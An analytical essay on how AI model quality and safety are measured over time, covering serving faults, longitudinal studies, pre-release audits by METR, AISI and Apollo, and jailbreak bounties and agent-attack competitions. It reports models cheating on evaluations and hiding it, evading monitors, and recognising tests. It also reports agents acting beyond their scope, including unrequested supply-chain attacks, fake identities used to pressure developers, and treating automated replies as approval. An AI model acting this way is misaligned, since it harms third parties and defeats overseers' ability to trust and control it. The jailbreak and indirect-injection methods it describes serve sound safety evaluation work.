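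Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025 were harder to detect. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong machines, and about 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted. The second, which began on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third came from new code for picking the next word. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding another bug, which could drop the most probable word from consideration. Whether that bug appeared depended on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

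Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its own evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, and three faults with different symptoms on different platforms produced contradictory complaints. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, as well as before a release.

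xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had faults that were shorter and much more visible. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X, where anyone can read the answers. In February 2025, an employee changed Grok's system prompt without approval, and for a short time Grok suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls. On May 14, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball salaries and business software. Users and journalists shared screenshots, and the replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

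xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, said that the change had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to have a team monitor its answers around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, on July 7, an update to related code brought back old instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and repeated extremist views. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that staff saw the replies the next morning and disabled the bot 16 hours after the update.

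xAI's statements describe no test of either change before it went live. An ordinary test might not have been enough in July. The restored instructions made Grok follow the posts already in a thread, so a tester who asked neutral questions in an empty conversation could have missed much of the problem.

| Change in 2025 | Began | Corrected | Duration | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | April 24 | Prompt change on April 27, old version back about April 29 | About 5 days | OpenAI |
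| Claude requests on the wrong machines | August 5 | Fix on September 4, in place everywhere by September 18 | 30 to 44 days | Anthropic |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25 | September 2 | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Most probable word dropped | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | 9 to 18 days | Anthropic |
| Grok's replies about South Africa | May 14 | May 14 | A few hours | Platformer |
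| Grok's antisemitic replies | July 7, 11 p.m. | July 8, about 3 p.m. | 16 hours | Engadget |

How quickly a fault was corrected depended more on how easy it was to see than on how much harm it did. Thousands of people could read the same offensive reply from Grok, whereas a Claude user who got a poor answer could not know whether other users did too. The misrouting fault, which was rare for most of August, lasted longest. These cases leave out faults that nobody noticed or that a company kept to itself. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classes 53% of 36 documented AI failures as silent, meaning they came to light only through a complaint, an audit or a manual review. This is one independent researcher's classification of incidents that became public, so it cannot show how many failures stay hidden.

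### Repeated tests by outsiders

Outsiders who want to notice such changes have to ask the same questions repeatedly. For *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent 1,000 questions to GPT-3.5 every day from March 5, 2023, and had 207 days of answers when they wrote up the results. They scored each answer by the share of its words that also appeared in a human reference answer. They asked each question three times a day and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

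The score changed in two jumps rather than drifting steadily. It averaged 0.282 until March 23, rose to about 0.296, stayed there for three months and then fell to 0.246 on June 28. To check that the score was stable between changes, Tu and colleagues split each period in half, and the halves differed by less than 0.001. The June drop came at about the time OpenAI would have moved the API to its newer version. On this evidence, a test result could hold for months and then go out of date overnight. But the score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it cannot show whether the answers became better or worse. An answer that explained an idea well through an unexpected comparison could score badly because the reference answer used other words.

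In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) designed their questions to separate changes in the models from changes in the world. They put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models nearly every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They started with 573 hand-written questions and asked each one plainly and in 21 variations, such as with "I am a Democrat" in front. Some questions, such as how a presidential election works or what a candidate did before 2024, had answers that the campaign should not affect. Others asked about current events and predictions. If answers to the first kind changed, the cause was probably the model, whereas a change only in answers to the second kind could also come from the news.

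Eight of the models had no internet access and served as a further control, because news could reach them only if the provider changed something. The researchers converted each answer into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from that model's average answer to the same question, on a scale where 0 means the vectors point in the same direction and 1 means they are unrelated.

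Several offline models changed abruptly on September 3, September 24 and October 2. Only the October change had a clear explanation, because OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from its May version to its August version that day. Cen and colleagues could not explain the September 3 change, which affected both Claude and GPT models, including dated Claude versions that should have stayed fixed. An alteration in the study's own software is another possibility, because it would be odd for two competitors to change their models on the same day, and the Perplexity model in the study changed then too. The paper does not report such an alteration.

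The changes were consistent but often trivial. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a question about vote shares by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, its answer included an apology but was otherwise much the same. A monitor this sensitive can detect a change, but a person still has to read the answers to judge whether it matters. The offline models' answers also varied from day to day, even with the randomness setting at zero, and Cen and colleagues could not identify why. Daily checks for changes will therefore produce some false alarms.

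The design had other weaknesses. To save money, the researchers cut off every response after 128 tokens. Models with web search often used those tokens to restate the question, so many of their recorded responses looked alike because they ended before the answer began. The researchers also queried most models through APIs, while voters mainly used chatbots, which have different prompts and filters. Using the chatbots would have required new accounts every day to keep earlier questions from influencing later answers. The team also had to add questions about Kamala Harris because Joe Biden left the race two days before the main run began. Despite efforts to save money, the project cost about $33,500, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

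NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps its test of leading chatbots current by using ten false claims that are circulating at the time. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rise followed two changes by the chatbot companies: the chatbots now declined fewer questions, and they could search the web.

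The doubling in false answers came partly from chatbots refusing fewer prompts. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a failure rate that counts refusals as failures, and that rate fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. Subtracting the false answers shows that the chatbots refused 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, so they still became less reliable on this test.

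Later figures are hard to combine into a single trend. NewsGuard (2025) reported a 40% failure rate for June 2025, counting both the 94 of 330 responses that were false (28%) and the 38 that gave no answer. The latest percentage on NewsGuard's public pages is from its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again in May but provides the results only in a report available on request.

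The fall from 35% in August 2025 to a little over 28% in January may mean very little. Every chatbot gets the same ten claims, so one claim that fools all of them adds ten percentage points. The August test covered 10 products instead of 11. The difficulty also depends on the news. NewsGuard found in June 2025 that the chatbots did badly on fast-moving events such as the war between Israel and Iran, when false reports had spread before accurate ones were available. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, similarly found that AI tools make more mistakes on topics where dubious sources are common and reliable ones scarce. An unchanged model can therefore give worse answers on one date than on another because it has worse material to search.

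Coverage of a chatbot's failures can become part of the material it draws on. A week after Grok's antisemitic replies, xAI added a line to the prompt of its Grok 4 model telling it not to trust web pages or X posts about its own identity. The programmer Simon Willison, whose blog post links to the change, explains that the line was meant to stop the model from giving its surname as Hitler (Willison, 2025).

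Publishing a test can also change what it measures. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR also tested the AI summaries at the top of search results, which did worse. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, its search engine stopped producing summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses and that such queries were rare in normal use.

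If NPR asked the same 30 questions again, the results would partly reflect these repairs, and better scores would be weak evidence of improvement on false stories outside the test. New questions avoid this problem, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. An evaluator can reduce both problems by keeping one fixed set secret, adding a fresh set each time and reporting the two results separately.

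### Better testers and corrected measurements

The same model can score very differently depending on how testers prompt it. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, the March version of GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1, as with 13, which gives 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1. The model got 83.6% of the questions right when the researchers asked it to work step by step, and 27.0% when they did not. An evaluator who learned this technique between two tests would have seen the model's score roughly triple on the same questions.

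Such improvements do not always need technical knowledge. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer, and that the second answer is usually better. An evaluator who does the same will measure higher accuracy than one who stops at the first answer. In a safety test, evaluators who have learned better ways to prompt a model can make it look more dangerous than it did a year earlier, even if the model is unchanged.

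Two results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, show how difficult it is to separate these causes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished one of the institute's cyber ranges in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), reported under the same model name, finished it in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to show that the success rate doubled. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and 6 successes with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The institute would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate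 of 30% from one of 60%.

Three successes in ten attempts are still enough to show that the April checkpoint could finish the range, which matters more to a defender than whether it does so 30% or 50% of the time. Recording how far each attempt got would help when comparing versions, because an attempt that fails at the last step and one that fails at the first both count as zero.

The calculation applied to the results can also be wrong. METR estimates a model's time horizon from its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the models themselves had not changed.

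Correcting only some of the figures in this way can distort a trend. Someone who compared one model's horizon from a table published in January 2026 with its successor's from a table published in April would be comparing an uncorrected number with a corrected one, and would probably underestimate the progress. METR could revise its earlier figures because it had kept the results for each task. An evaluator who keeps only the final percentage has to rerun the whole test, and by then the provider may have withdrawn the old version of the model.

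## One-off audits and what they detect

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It derived three estimates of the model's time horizon from a single set of test runs and trusted none of them. The largest estimate was more than twenty times the smallest. METR had an established set of tasks and much better access than an ordinary customer, so neither inexperience nor secrecy explains the result.

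Most one-off audits follow the same steps. The evaluator and the developer agree on a scope, and the developer provides access. The evaluator prepares the tests, tries to get the model's best performance and analyses the results. The developer then reviews a draft before the evaluator publishes it. A choice or accident at any step can narrow what the published finding covers.

### Scope and access

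METR focused more on what Sol could do than on how it tended to behave, reasoning that, for current models, limited capability is the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because this conclusion is about ability, it would not carry over to a more capable model, even one that behaved the same way.

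OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, which, judging by its name, lacked the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a risk questionnaire that METR had used in an earlier pilot, and a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

Gaps in access can also prevent useful comparisons. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, it could read the reasoning of Astra and the older GPT-5.5, but not that of Sol, the model Astra was replacing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at the same reasoning effort, Astra recognised in its reasoning that it was in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Without Sol's reasoning, Apollo could not say whether Astra did this more often than Sol.

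### Test environments and elicitation

The evaluator next needs tasks and somewhere to run them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. In results published in December 2026, two OpenAI models took control of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake had let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and no security staff were watching for intruders. The models still had to invent techniques and build their own tools, but the network was easier to attack than the one AISI had designed.

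A test environment can also be too open. In July 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs of one cyber challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. According to OpenAI, AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. The instructions identified the simulated networks as in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but AISI meant everything outside the simulation to be off limits.

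Elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do, takes time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI describes spending two weeks improving the software around a leading model, including its system prompt and tools, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best version also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to solve a quarter of the tasks. An evaluator who stops at the first working set-up, or sets a low limit on computing, will therefore tend to underestimate the model. AISI found that raising the computing limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

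But the more an evaluator adapts the set-up to one model, the harder that model is to compare with others. METR ran Sol on its ReAct harness, a fairly simple program that has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and used the same Time Horizon 1.1 tasks it had used for earlier models. This should have made Sol easy to compare with them.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

Sol cheated often, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on this harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR adds that the instructions and the wording of the tasks can also influence the rate.

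The analysts then had to decide how to score those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way analysts score cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose a model tries a 30-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 50% if analysts discard those six attempts. The same ten attempts could therefore put the time horizon well below 30 hours, well above it or at 30 hours.

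Each treatment also relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with software work it did not do, although finding the shortcut may take skill. Discarding them assumes that cheating is unrelated to task difficulty, which is unlikely if models cheat more when they are stuck. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

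METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and the highest was far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. It still judged that Sol was not much better at software and research than the best existing models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The deep access helped because METR could use confidential evidence when its own measurement failed. But readers cannot check those scores, and a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model departs from it.

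Cheating also occurs in models other than Sol and on tasks other than METR's. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score from an agent test is now hard to interpret unless the evaluator says how many attempts involved cheating and how it counted them.

### The developer's review

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the post for confidential information, not for its conclusions about safety. It reports that it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. It also defends the arrangement, arguing that a company can share more technical detail if it can prevent accidental leaks.

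METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public can rely on.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show how far such a right can extend. They define confidential information to include the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the assessor discovered by using that model. If testers found a serious problem in a model and OpenAI then withheld the model, these terms could keep the finding private, even though other developers might learn from it.

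OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. This policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants access to the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The right of approval affects how much weight readers should give to a lack of bad news. METR's post is fairly credible because it includes unwelcome findings, such as that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. If OpenAI's assessors publish nothing alarming about some other model, an outsider cannot tell whether they found nothing or were not permitted to publish what they found.

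### GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, which it described in full on September 28, 2026, shows what an evaluator can learn from a model without its outer safeguards. OpenAI switched off, or allowed AISI to switch off, the cyber classifiers that block hacking activity. AISI then placed Astra in simulations of difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would keep to the exercise or attack outside software that might help it.

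Astra completed a supply chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were out of scope. In the simulation, Astra created false identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

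With the classifiers on, AISI might have seen many blocked actions and learned little about what the model would have done next. Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. AISI also had access to the model's reasoning, which showed that Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval even though it had noted that the message was probably automated. Someone who saw only the conversation could have mistaken this for an honest misunderstanding.

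The result also contradicts the general impression from OpenAI's own tests. In one test, OpenAI gave each model a very hard hacking problem with a tempting but unauthorised target nearby. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, whereas AISI used a different kind of temptation and found Astra worse than Sol. The results can both be right, because a model may have learned to leave one sort of target alone without learning the general rule. OpenAI published AISI's initial findings in its system card, next to its own more favourable ones.

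The figure of 29.2% is the attack rate AISI measured in simulations of its scenario. To estimate how often the public product attacks other people's software, one would multiply the share of real sessions that resemble the scenario by the attack rate in those sessions and by the share of attacks that the safeguards miss. AISI did not measure the first or last of these, or the attack rate in real sessions. Few customers ask for anything like a hard security exercise with apparently accidental internet access. OpenAI also designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, and it monitors public sessions in which Astra uses tools.

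Small changes to the scenario greatly changed the rate. OpenAI's September 3 system card reports that AISI had earlier counted 60 cases in 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, so the later 29.2% may reflect a different mix of scenarios or a different definition of a completed attack. The comparison between models is more informative than any of these rates, as long as each model faced the same conditions.

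AISI considers the test's main limitation to be that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. Other language models generated all the responses to its actions, and Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were not real, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. A model that behaves badly when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it sometimes makes this mistake.

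### Repeated tests of safeguards

AISI also tests how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested. AISI also measures how long an expert takes to find one, so that it can compare systems that all have a universal jailbreak.

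AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the first system's safeguards against requests related to biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Bypassing the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The developers had added safety training and real-time conversation filters, and had worked harder at finding and fixing jailbreaks. The roughly fortyfold increase in expert effort is substantial progress, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

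The comparison covers only one pair of systems, and the time depends on the attackers' skill and luck. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found that jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find, even in the same model, and that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic methods that anyone could look up. Safeguards did not automatically improve as models became more capable. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

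In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, The Decoder reports. This does not show that safeguards had weakened since the earlier seven-hour result, which came from a test on biology rather than hacking. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the published result shows only that the earlier version was vulnerable.

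Expert hours may also become less useful as a measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can do much of the search, the difficulty of an attack depends less on an expert's time and more on how many attempts an attacker can make before the provider notices and closes the account. A one-off test can estimate the time to a first jailbreak, but only the provider can observe how quickly it catches real attackers.

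### A few days to test

Apollo tested Astra for three days, whereas outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Apollo had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of those three days. Automation still allowed Apollo to collect a lot of data. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

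With samples of that size, chance cannot explain the difference. Yet OpenAI reports that Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of the samples, and the short period limited what Apollo could do about this. More runs of the same scenario would have made the measured rates more precise without resolving the doubt about what they showed. Apollo needed time to build more convincing scenarios.

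AISI had a similar problem when it examined whether people could still monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. These abilities could help a model evade a monitor. But AISI did not have time to finish testing Astra on longer tasks with tools, and it made no claim about whether Astra would evade a monitor.

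Longer tasks make a short testing period more restrictive. On Zero Energy, a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. An evaluator with three days could start many such runs at once, but would barely have time to find a configuration mistake, fix it and rerun the test. They also couldn't spend two weeks on elicitation, as in AISI's earlier experiment.

Evaluators have responded partly with better tools. AISI has released one program that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, and another that helps people find the important parts of an agent's long transcript. But designing a new test after a surprising result still takes people who understand the subject and have access to the model while they work.

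### Where one-off audits work best

Specialists can find problems that take several kinds of knowledge to detect. In 2025, a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped the team learn how the system worked, and the team later tested the released version. It found two new software vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers could not use them because of other protections in the product. A tester who knew only conventional software security might have stopped there. After further analysis, the team combined the vulnerabilities with an attack on the model itself and succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

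A defined team can also give the same tasks to models from competing companies, as AISI does with its 95 short cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. The small gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview may mean little, but the gap of more than 20 points between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is useful to anyone deciding which models need the strongest safeguards. Open testing cannot easily provide such a comparison, because testers choose different targets and put in different amounts of effort.

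An audit before release can also inform a decision while the developer can still delay the model or restrict access. A few successful attempts can be enough to inform that decision, as they were for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated network attack from AISI in 2 of 10 attempts.

Failure is harder to interpret. If GPT-5.5 had failed all ten times, its true success rate could still have been as high as 31%, and the evaluators would not know whether a better harness or a larger computing budget would have changed the result. A one-off audit is therefore better at showing that a dangerous capability exists than at ruling one out. When an audit tests behaviour, the model may also act well because it recognises the test. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. It warned that a future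 model with far fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them, and that no traditional evaluation before release could settle this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

Astra, released about three months later, gives practical grounds for this concern. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but it also mentioned being in a test more often and had more control over what its reasoning revealed. Astra may well be better behaved, but when OpenAI instructed it to underperform and hide this, the company's monitors missed most of the attempts.

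Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the Zero Energy network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's Sol failed on every attempt, so an evaluator who tested only Sol could accurately have reported that the network withstood OpenAI's model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it finished, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a typical cost of $168.

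## Bounties and public competitions and what they detect

A bounty programme or public competition opens testing to anyone who accepts its rules, instead of using an audit team. The organiser chooses the target and what it will pay for, and these two choices largely determine what the testers find. It does not choose the testers' methods and may not know who will take part.

### How a programme works

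The organiser first names a target and the kind of failure it wants people to find. In spring 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its unreleased safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), participants tried to get past the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic selected participants from an earlier programme and from new applicants, to keep the group small enough to answer submissions quickly.

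The rules also permit testing that would otherwise look like misuse. A company may investigate users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, and it could easily mistake someone testing without permission for an attacker. The permission has limits, though, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers only jailbreaks of the classifiers. People who find an ordinary software vulnerability have to report it through a separate channel.

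Judging large numbers of submissions requires software. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which participants could try an attack, see what the agent did, and submit only the attempts that seemed to have worked. For most scenarios, a program then checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply against written criteria.

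Automatic graders also make mistakes. In a public test of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025, the grader was a version of Claude, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% on one question, because of their content. Most users ran the grader again when this happened.

The organiser also has to remove duplicates. Software bounties usually pay only the first person to report a vulnerability, and an engineer can tell when two reports concern the same line of code. Jailbreaks have no line of code to compare, and two of them may use the same trick in different words. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so an attack with one changed word still counted as new.

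After the judging, the developer tries to repair the flaws, and the organiser decides who may see the attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American government AI institutes. It published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models. Withholding the rest keeps attacks that work on the closed models away from criminals, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking the judging.

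### What the reward encourages

Participants look for whatever earns money, as the judges at the OLMo event learned from their $50 award for single prompts. A Gray Swan competition in 2025 rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model. Participants produced more than 62,000 successes for $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. In its February 2025 test, Anthropic paid $55,000 to four winners, one of whom had a universal jailbreak.

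Participants can earn more by reusing a working attack in every scenario if the organiser pays per success, whereas a bounty for a universal jailbreak gives them reason to spend days making one method work on every question. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of its questions.

Willison criticised Anthropic for making a single universal jailbreak the goal, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains Anthropic's reasons. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed answers about many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works reliably on nearly every question would therefore help that person far more than one that works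 once.

That argument is convincing for weapons that take many steps to make, but weaker where a single answer, such as working malicious code, can do the damage. Anthropic tied payment to how many questions a participant answered, so partial success had some value, but the largest reward still drew effort towards universal methods.

### The agent competition of March and April 2025

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan ran what it called the largest public competition of its kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. The agents used 22 models, some not yet released, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. AISI and several of the developers sponsored the competition, and government experts decided appeals against the automatic judge's rulings.

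Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, a set of rules and simulated tools. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and an instruction to open only the current user's. The participant had to make it reveal another patient's record. New scenarios appeared each week, and participants did not know which model they were attacking.

Participants could attack an agent directly, by writing to it in the chat, or indirectly, by planting instructions in something it would read, such as a log file. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. An evaluator who only chats with an agent would therefore miss the attacks most likely to succeed.

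These percentages are shares of user sessions. Successes made up only about 3.4% of all 1.8 million attempts, presumably because one session could include several attempts. Someone who compared the session rate from this competition with the attempt rate from another could conclude that models had become much safer when only the denominator had changed.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate was close to 100% for most models, and most had failed in nearly every scenario after between ten and a hundred attacks.

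All the attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results are a better guide to what happens when an attacker can copy other people's methods. They do not describe an ordinary person's first ten tries. The collection also had only about 107 attacks per scenario on average, so a hundred queries used almost all of it.

Copying works because attacks transfer between models. Attacks that succeeded on the more resistant models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, which needed only a new request inserted each time, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

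The competition has two main limits as evidence about deployed products. The agents worked in simulations, whereas a real product may have extra filters and confirmation steps, or software faults that a simulation leaves out. The competition also lasted only one month, so its success rates describe the models of spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when participants had already practised on other models, which may have raised their success rate against it and skewed the comparison.

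### Results on newer models

Gray Swan ran its next large competition on agents in late 2025, with stricter criteria for a successful attack. The attack had to be indirect, and in nearly every scenario the agent also had to hide what it had done. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and then leave it out of a normal-looking summary.

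Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. All 13 models failed on some attempts, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded.

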